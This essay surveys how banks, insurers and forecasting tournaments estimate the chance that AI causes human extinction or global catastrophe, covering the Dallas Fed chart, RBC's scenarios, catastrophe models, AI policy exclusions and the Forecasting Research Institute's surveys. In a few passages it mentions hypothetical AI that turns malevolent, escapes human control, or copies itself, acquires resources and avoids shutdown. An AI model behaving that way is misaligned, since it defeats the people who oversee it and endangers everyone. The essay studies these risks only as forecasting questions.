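In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank, published a chart that includes human extinction. The chart accompanies *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article by two of the bank's researchers, Wynne and Derr. It shows American GDP per person since 1870 and several paths it could take up to 2050. One path continues the historical growth of about 1.9% a year. Another rises steeply because machines learn to produce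 everything. A third shows what happens if machines surpass people, turn malevolent and cause human extinction.

Wynne and Derr call the two extreme lines hypothetical and say there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They consider it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which would make Americans a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. They also say the views are their own, not those of the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System. The chart is therefore not a central bank's forecast of extinction.

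In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey objected that neither extreme line rests on a model or even a spreadsheet. He is right that the extinction line doesn't measure anything. It is also slightly strange to draw it on this chart, since GDP per person is undefined when there are no people. But Wynne and Derr did not present it as an estimate, and economists often draw scenarios they think unlikely. Richey's preferred evidence, the steady growth of the past 150 years, can't rule out extinction, because it comes entirely from years in which people survived.

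"Little weight" could still be enough to matter. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years raises income in 2050 by about 3%. If there were a 3% chance of extinction by then, and we counted extinction as zero income, the expected gain would disappear. So Wynne and Derr's optimistic conclusion about the average outcome requires the chance of extinction to be well below 3%. They may believe it is, but their only argument is the lack of evidence.

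### RBC's scenarios

Among banks, the Royal Bank of Canada comes closest to giving a probability of disaster. Lascelles (2026), chief economist at RBC Global Asset Management, assigns probabilities to several economic scenarios in *The promise and peril of AI*. RBC Wealth Management published the article on 14 May, with estimates dated 9 March.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Minor general-purpose technology | 25% |
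| Major general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity | 45% |
| Unprecedented disruptor: mixed results | 24% |
| Unprecedented disruptor: utopia | 3% |
| Unprecedented disruptor: dystopia | 3% |

The 3% for dystopia is the probability of an economic collapse, not of extinction. In that scenario, companies replace many of their workers with AI, the workers cut their spending, and the fall in demand causes a deep recession and then more layoffs. Even the AI developers end up poor. Someone looking for a bank's p(doom) could easily attach this number to the wrong outcome, as Oxera and Andrew Leigh did with Ord's one in six.

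Lascelles admits that dystopia feels more plausible than utopia. He gives dystopia a probability of only 3% because he expects governments to step in before the economy collapses, for example by taxing the computing power that AI uses and spending the money on displaced workers. This is a sensible argument about unemployment, but it would not apply to an AI that people could no longer control, since a tax works only on companies that still have to obey the law.

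The table's five probabilities add up to 100%, which taken literally leaves no chance of extinction. Lascelles almost certainly didn't mean that. He was writing for investors, and the natural reading is that the odds apply only if they survive. If he thought there was a 5% chance of extinction, he could multiply every probability by 0.95 and add a sixth row for extinction. The 45% would become about 43%, and his clients would have no reason to change their investments.

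## Insurers

No insurer appears to have published a probability of human extinction, even though insurers price rare disasters. Lloyd's of London (a marketplace of more than fifty insurance companies), Swiss Re and Munich Re (reinsurers, which insure other insurers) and the French insurer AXA all write about catastrophes at length. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university group that builds disaster scenarios with Lloyd's, does too. They publish loss forecasts, scenarios for global shocks and rankings of the risks that worry people.

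### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model estimates how much an insurer might have to pay out in a year on the property it covers, such as 1,000 houses on a stretch of coast, and how likely each amount is.

The modellers begin with the hazard. Using weather records and the physics of storms, they simulate thousands of storms that could hit the coast and give each one a yearly frequency. The next step is exposure, meaning what stands in the way and what it would cost to replace, which here is £300,000 a house. Vulnerability is the share of that value that a storm of a given strength destroys. The modellers then work out the insurer's loss by applying the terms of the policies. In this example each owner pays the first £5,000 of any damage. Three storms are enough to show the method:

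| Storm | Chance per year | Damage to each house | Insurer pays | Chance per year of paying at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2% | 5% | £10 million | 2.6% |
| Severe | 0.5% | 20% | £55 million | 0.6% |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 50% | £145 million | 0.1% |

For each storm, the last column adds up the frequencies of all the storms that would cost at least as much. Plotting these totals against the size of the loss gives the exceedance curve, the main product of a catastrophe model. Multiplying each payout by its frequency and adding the results gives an average loss of £620,000 a year, so the insurer has to charge at least £620 a house before adding its own costs and profit.

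Swiss Re publishes similar figures for natural disasters worldwide. According to Insurance Business' *Swiss Re maps London Market's AI, cyber and nat-cat outlook*, the company expects insured losses of about $148 billion in 2026, with a roughly 10% chance of a peak year in which they could reach $320 billion. Insured losses in 2025 were $107 billion.

These results are only as reliable as the frequencies used to calculate them. Geographical magazine argues that models based on historical data can't keep up with climate change, even for floods and storms, which happen every year.

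### Why the method fails for extinction

Exposure and vulnerability are trivial for extinction, because everyone is exposed and the damage is 100%. The model therefore only returns the hazard rate that the analyst entered. For example, if the analyst enters an extinction rate of 0.1% a year, the model will return a 0.1% chance per year of losing everyone.

Storm modellers can check their estimated frequencies against the storms that occur, but nobody can check an extinction estimate this way. Beard and colleagues' *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan as saying that apocalyptic claims can't be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". For AI, there isn't even the kind of indirect evidence that astronomers have for asteroids.

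Insurance also depends on losses being largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses against fire, and each has a 1% chance of burning down this year. If the fires are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and is very unlikely to get more than 130. If the houses all burn down together or not at all, the average is still 100 claims a year, but there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, far more than premiums set for independent fires would cover.

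COVID-19 was a mild example of many losses occurring at once. Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s of London Sees Global Pandemic Insurance Losses Above Previous Estimate* (2020) quotes Lloyd's chairman, Bruce Carnegie-Brown, describing a pandemic as being "everywhere at the same time". Firms at Lloyd's faced claims from 16 lines of business. Yet the disease killed well under 1% of the world's population, and insurers, courts and banks kept working, whereas extinction would leave no one to make or pay claims.

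### The 1-in-200-year rule

Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers since 2016, a company must hold enough capital to survive the next twelve months with a probability of 99.5%. This means it must be able to absorb a loss that is exceeded only once in 200 years on average, but it doesn't have to hold capital for larger losses. Britain kept the same standard after leaving the EU.

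The coastal insurer would need enough money to cover the £55 million storm, since the chance of a bigger loss is only 0.1%. The regulator accepts that the £145 million storm could bankrupt it.

Some of the extinction estimates fall on one side of this line and some on the other:

| Estimate | Rate per year | Return period | Compared with 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, extinction | 0.1% | 1,000 years | Beyond |
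| Ord, existential catastrophe from AI | 0.105% | 950 years | Beyond |
| Hubinger, extinction from AI | At least 1.05% | 95 years or less | Inside |
| BCA Research in 2023, extinction from AI | At least 2.5% | 40 years or less | Inside |

An insurer that accepted Stern's figure could leave extinction out of its capital calculation because it is too rare. Under Hubinger's figure, extinction would be about twice as likely as the losses an insurer has to prepare for, so rarity would not justify leaving it out.

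The 0.5% threshold is also higher than it sounds, because a constant risk of 0.5% a year adds up to a 39% chance over a century. A danger with a one in three chance of killing everyone by 2126 would fall below the threshold if the risk were spread evenly. This is a sensible standard for an insurance company, which can raise its prices or stop selling a policy next year, but it would be a bad one for a civilisation. The twelve-month horizon has a similar effect, since a calculation made in 2026 would leave out a peak in the danger from AI in 2032.

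In practice Hubinger's figure would not force an insurer to hold more capital either, because the rule is meant to ensure that insurers can pay policyholders. But someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone may well think it is at least as likely to cause a disaster with survivors, such as a long failure of the power grid. An insurer that took Hubinger's figure seriously would have good reason to model such a disaster, because it would produce an enormous number of claims.

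### Lloyd's cyber scenario

Lloyd's does publish estimates for some disasters on that scale. With the Cambridge centre it has modelled a series of "systemic" risks, meaning unlikely events that could hit many industries or national economies at once. In October 2023 Lloyd’s (2023) released one about a cyber attack on a major payments system used by banks and other financial companies. The modellers compared the world's GDP over five years with what they would expect if there were no attack, at three levels of severity:

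| Severity | Lost GDP over five years | Stated probability | Stated return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied by the other figures) | 0.50% | 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1,000 years |

The probability-weighted average loss across the three attacks is $3.5 trillion, of which the United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. Multiplying the average by the chance that any of the three happens gives an expected loss of $140 billion. Cyber insurance premiums totalled just over $9 billion in 2022, so insurers would cover very little of the loss.

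Lloyd's says it based the probabilities on "several risk factors" but doesn't name them in the announcement. No attack of this kind has ever happened, so there is no record of how often one occurs, and the two decimal places in 3.32% are hard to justify. The number is probably expert judgement, presented more formally.

Lloyd's also seems to have the time period wrong. It describes the probabilities as covering the next five years, but an event with a return period of 30 years has a chance of about 3.3% in one year and 15% in five. If the return periods are right, the probabilities are annual, and the chance of at least one of the three attacks in five years is about 18% instead of 4%. The Lloyd's *Research methodology* defines probability as the likelihood over five years but gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. Readers of extinction estimates can mix up time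 periods in the same way.

Lloyd's would reply that the scenarios are meant to explore plausible futures, not predict them. Lloyd's also keeps these scenarios separate from the disaster scenarios that its insurers have to run. That is reasonable, and a company could learn a lot from imagining a month without card payments even if the estimated probability is wrong.

Extinction isn't missing from this series because it is too rare. The extreme cyber attack has about the same annual rate as Stern's extinction, and Lloyd's was willing to put a price on it. The scenarios just stop at much smaller disasters:

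| Scenario | Worst loss over five years | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | $4.8 trillion | 0.7% |
| Solar storm | $9.1 trillion | 1.4% |
| Cyber attack | $16 trillion | About 2.5% |
| Pandemic | $41.7 trillion | 6.4% |

The solar storm figures come from Insurance Post's *Lloyd’s predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss*. Lloyd’s (2024) modelled the worst level of its volcano scenario on the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia. Tambora caused crop failures on the other side of the world, but a supereruption of the kind in RAND's assessment for Congress would be several times larger. The pandemic scenario also stays close to past experience, because it draws on earlier pandemics and data from COVID-19.

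If Stern's rate of 0.1% is roughly right, extinction has a larger expected loss than a pandemic on Lloyd's own measure, GDP lost over five years. Lloyd's pandemic figures imply that the world should produce about $650 trillion in that time. If everyone died at the start, all of it would be lost, so a 0.1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $650 billion. Lloyd's (2024) gives an expected loss of $396 billion for a pandemic. Lost GDP is a strange way to measure the death of everyone, and even the larger figure is very incomplete because it leaves out everything after the fifth year.

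### AXA's ranking of fears

AXA instead has the polling company Ipsos survey people about the risks they fear. For Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 3,595 experts in 57 countries and 23,000 members of the public in 18 countries ranked 25 risks for the next five to ten years. AXA employed 82% of the experts, mainly in risk management, and most of the others worked in financial services.

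In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts ranked AI and big data first for the first time, up from fourth in 2025, while climate change fell to second. Among the public, AI rose from seventh to second. Only 9% of the experts who ranked AI among their top risks think public authorities are well prepared for it. The ranking varies by country. Whitehead (2026), in *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI*, reports that experts in Morocco were more worried about cyber attacks than about AI.

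The experts' rankings can't be turned into a probability of extinction. An expert might put AI first because it could kill everyone, or because it will probably cause a lot of expensive lawsuits. Rankings also change with the news. Climate change topped the experts' list every year from 2018 to 2025 except 2020, when there was a pandemic, though its long-run danger surely didn't fall that year.

In January, the German insurer Allianz's annual survey ranked AI second among business risks, up from tenth (Allianz, 2026). AI's score of 32%, which readers could easily mistake for a probability, is the share of respondents who picked it as one of the most important risks. Boards in the Lloyd's market also rank AI second, behind geopolitical risk, according to ANZIIF's *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026).

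### AI exclusions

Insurers have started excluding AI from some policies because they are worried about it. Clubic's *L'IA grimpe au classement des risques des assureurs français* (2026) reports that large American insurers have obtained the right to stop covering it, while French insurers rank it as their industry's biggest opportunity.

The American company Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect companies and their directors against lawsuits. It applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, including AI-written content and promises made by chatbots.

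Neither wording mentions extinction. Taken literally, an exclusion for injuries caused by generative AI would apply to the death of every policyholder, but an insurer would save no money by excluding extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The omission is therefore no evidence that insurers think extinction is unlikely.

Insurers have much more ordinary losses in mind than human extinction. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market, nearly all of them underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and at what price). CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* reports that they saw the greatest potential impact from AI in professional indemnity, which pays when a firm's bad advice or poor work costs a client money. *Ready or Not*, a report published by the broker Lockton (2026) with the company Armilla AI, gives the example of a customer service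 chatbot that makes incorrect warranty promises to buyers. A cyber policy may not pay for the resulting loss because no hacking was involved.

Uncertainty about existing policies is one motive for the exclusions. *AI tops AXA’s risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the broker WTW as saying that clients are asking whether their policies cover losses from generative AI. *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that Lloyd's has raised similar questions about cyber cover. In the same message, Lloyd's warned that cyber insurance rates were falling. This is some evidence that insurers don't think an AI catastrophe is close, though competition can push prices down whatever underwriters believe.

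The other motive is the risk of correlated losses. If 10,000 firms use the same AI model and a faulty update costs each of them £500,000, their insurers face £5 billion in claims at once. Baiju Devani, a co-founder of Armilla, told Global Reinsurance that AI will cause systemic events and that only the timing is uncertain. Armilla sells AI insurance, so it benefits from that belief, but the reasoning is sound because so many companies rely on a handful of models.

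An exclusion is weak evidence about an event's probability. Home insurance has excluded war and nuclear accidents for decades, in peaceful countries as well as dangerous ones, because a single event could produce more claims than an insurer could pay. The AI exclusions similarly suggest that insurers find AI losses hard to price and fear many at once. They would make equally good business sense whether the chance of extinction this century is one in a million or one in six.

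## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

No insurer seems to have published an extinction probability, but the Forecasting Research Institute has collected hundreds. Josh Rosenberg, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock run the institute, which studies how to improve people's forecasts. It held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and RAND later reproduced the tournament's nuclear probabilities for Congress.

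Karger explains the project's origins in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Toby Ord had just published his estimates in *The Precipice*, and COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey to compare with Ord's personal estimates but couldn't find one.

### The 2022 tournament

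The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Some accounts swap these numbers, but the institute's more detailed description of its recruitment gives 80 experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest have done very well on a public forecasting site. Superforecasters' records cover questions that can usually be settled within a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election.

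Participants first made their forecasts alone. The institute then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. In the third stage, it merged these teams and told the superforecasters and experts to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave written reasons at every stage, totaling more than five million words.

Every participant had to estimate the chances of human extinction and of global catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute spent about six months on its definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to human extinction. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

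### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For the shorter-run questions, the institute set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It calculated these with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. One common rule penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If someone believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The average penalty they should expect is

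q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't do anything about q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so honesty pays.

Paying forecasters by a quadratic scoring rule works badly for extinction. Someone who believes the chance is 1% but reports 0.001% has understated it a thousandfold, yet adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty. Forecasters also can't collect a bonus after extinction, so one who cares only about the money can ignore the outcomes in which everyone dies. That leaves a penalty of p², where p is the reported probability, and the best report is then zero whatever the forecaster believes. Even without these problems, few people would work harder today for $10 in 2100.

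*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict each other's judgements. The tournament used this method by asking each participant to give their own probability of extinction and then predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The institute could check those predictions without waiting until 2100. If you expect a careful group to get close to the truth, working out the truth is a good way to predict its answer. The method depends heavily on the group, though, and Karger points out that someone asked to predict what a random New Yorker would say about a complex topic might just answer 50%.

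Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have answers. Karger says they split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. They paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the third no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. This is good evidence for the method on short-run questions, where superforecasters have a strong record. But if superforecasters share a mistake about AI, other forecasters earn more under reciprocal scoring by repeating it.

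The institute mostly reports the answers that people gave without any incentive, so this method had little effect on the tournament's best-known extinction figures. The institute found that participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of disaster. This might mean that better forecasters worry less, but it is also easier to predict the views of a group you agree with.

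To encourage good arguments, the institute gave cash prizes to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

### The figures for 2100

The institute published the main medians in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in 2023, and Karger gave others in the interview. In the AI rows, "experts" means only the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
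|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | About the same |
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |

The experts' 6% over 78 years implies an extinction risk of about 0.08% a year, close to the Stern team's 0.1%. The superforecasters' 1% implies about 0.013% a year. For AI alone, the specialists' 3% implies 0.04% a year. Evan Hubinger's statement implies at least 25 times that risk, although it covers only the next decade, when the danger might be greatest.

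The specialists and superforecasters disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about whether that catastrophe would kill everyone. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. This is about 25% for the specialists and just under 20% for the superforecasters. Both are high if RAND's arguments about the difficulty of killing everyone are right.

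One of Karger's favourite results is that both groups gave practically the same figures for asteroids and similar hazards, where they could look up a frequency. If experts were simply gloomier than other people, or worse at handling small numbers, they should have given higher figures there too. The agreement makes it more likely that the gap over AI is a real disagreement about AI, though it doesn't show who is right.

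### The trouble with small probabilities

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

He and his colleagues then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of rare events and their known probabilities. The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI figure fell by a factor of 600,000, although the respondents had received no new information about AI. This appears to be the experiment that Grace and colleagues mention in their survey of AI researchers.

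The smaller figures aren't necessarily better. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They seem to have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and looked for a number to match.

A list of known probabilities can help when the true answer is similar to the examples. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez knew enough about bees and lightning to compare them, and nobody has a similar way to compare lightning with AI.

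Critics asked whether the superforecasters and experts would also have answered differently if the institute had asked for odds or shown them a list. A member of the institute's staff replied, in a personal capacity, that most of the experts already held considered views and that superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but a critic pointed out that an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still be enormous. By September 2024 the institute hadn't repeated the experiment on either group. Until someone does, readers have reason to be very careful about the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.01%.

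### Who took part and who left

Of those who started, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger accepts that this was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. He is less worried about the final figures because he thinks those who left would not have changed their forecasts much. The institute now prefers separate surveys to four months of online discussion, and used such surveys for a later study of 100 nuclear experts.

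The experts were not a random sample. About 500 people applied after the institute advertised and contacted research groups, and its assistants then decided who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some subjects also had few experts. Karger says there were about ten for nuclear war, so replacing a couple of them could have noticeably changed the 0.55% estimate for nuclear extinction.

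This selection could have pushed the results in either direction. People who are very worried about AI may have been too busy working on it to spend months on a tournament, which would make the experts' figure too low. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, so the superforecasters' figure may be too high. Karger responds that the experts' answers are similar to earlier published estimates. This is only partly reassuring, since many of those estimates came from the same community.

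He also rejects the idea that the truth must lie between the two groups' estimates. Both could be far too high or far too low.

### Why the arguments changed so little

During the tournament, the AI specialists' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, moving slightly further from the specialists' original estimate. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, because people on the same team influenced each other and the news may have reassured the experts. So many experts left that the median could also have fallen without much persuasion.

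Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Ideal reasoners would have treated the other side's confidence and arguments as evidence and revised their forecasts. The researchers suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were at less risk of being embarrassingly wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

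This explanation fits the evidence, but it isn't the only one. Someone who reasonably expects AI to develop normally for years and then become very dangerous would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The researchers' explanation should also apply to sceptics, since they are no more likely to be held to account for their forecasts about 2100.

Another possibility is that the arguments weren't very good. Several participants complained in comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One lost interest when nobody on the team started a discussion, and another estimated that only about a third of the team joined in. A sceptic thought most of the worried participants had a superficial understanding of machine learning. A biology expert couldn't persuade the superforecasters about engineered diseases, partly because rules against sharing dangerous information kept the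 expert from giving details. Karger remembers experts citing Ord's book and superforecasters replying that it was just one philosopher's opinion. He also saw some excellent exchanges, and says critics can always claim that people should have spent longer on a study.

The two sides also disagreed little about the near term. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about what would follow. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. They also disagreed about whether people could align such systems with human values and whether governments would restrict them. Events between June and October 2022 were unlikely to settle these disagreements.

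### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether a longer and more focused argument would help. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, talked on video calls and questioned outside experts.

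The Forecasting Research Institute asked about "existential catastrophe" but defined it more narrowly than Ord did. Its definition covered only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It would exclude a future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI systems they can never remove.

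The sceptics' median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, neither median represents the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything they had heard from the sceptics.

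Poor engagement therefore probably didn't cause the stalemate, especially as each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute next looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change people's minds. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2% and its absence would raise it to 29.7%, the weighted average is still 25%, but the participant expects to learn a lot from whether the event happens.

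One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Karger says the sceptics gave the event about a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it happened. They still expected to learn almost nothing from waiting, because they thought the event so unlikely.

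The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the longer term. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but they expected the danger to come later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

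This agreement covers many outcomes besides extinction. At a constant rate, a 30% probability over a thousand years would be about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe by then. The sceptics must have expected most of the harm to come later or to fall short of existential catastrophe.

The two groups disagreed most deeply about which past cases to learn from. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The groups also disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, a question RAND later studied.

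In the tournament, too, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. They may simply have been pessimists. Karger also suggests that the world may be fragile in ways that affect every hazard, or that these people may expect AI to make the other hazards worse.

### How the forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

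| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did clearly worse. The experts gave each of the four results 2 to 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four largely reflect AI improving faster than expected, so the combined evidence is much closer in strength to a single ratio of 2 to 4.

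The groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. The superforecasters and experts were both far too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

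Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen. Their better score on AI may come partly from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, and not only from knowing more about AI.

Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one based on no change and the other on existing trends continuing. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen, which gave an advantage to formulas that assume no surprises.

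The accuracy scores did not settle the disagreement about extinction, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

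More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed that figure by July.

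Forecasters can underestimate AI progress without underestimating extinction risk if they think very capable AI would be safe. But in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when told to assume that AI as capable as people, or powerful enough to transform the economy, would arrive by 2070. So if they greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress, their 0.38% should be considerably higher by their own reasoning.

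### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project surveys the same people every month to track how their views change. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues chose the kind of people policymakers would consult, which partly answers the complaint about how the tournament found its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers from think tanks. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

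The panel has also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event causes "the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion in damages". The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Unusually, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts. Both groups saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

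A single plane crash could meet that threshold, so the 70% has almost no bearing on extinction. The panel's question about global catastrophe is closer. It concerns a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
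|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Even the optimists agree that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity dies.

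Combining these conditional figures into one overall probability requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report gave average answers of 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow and the rest for something in between. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that the institute had asked the experts what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events, not how likely rapid progress was.

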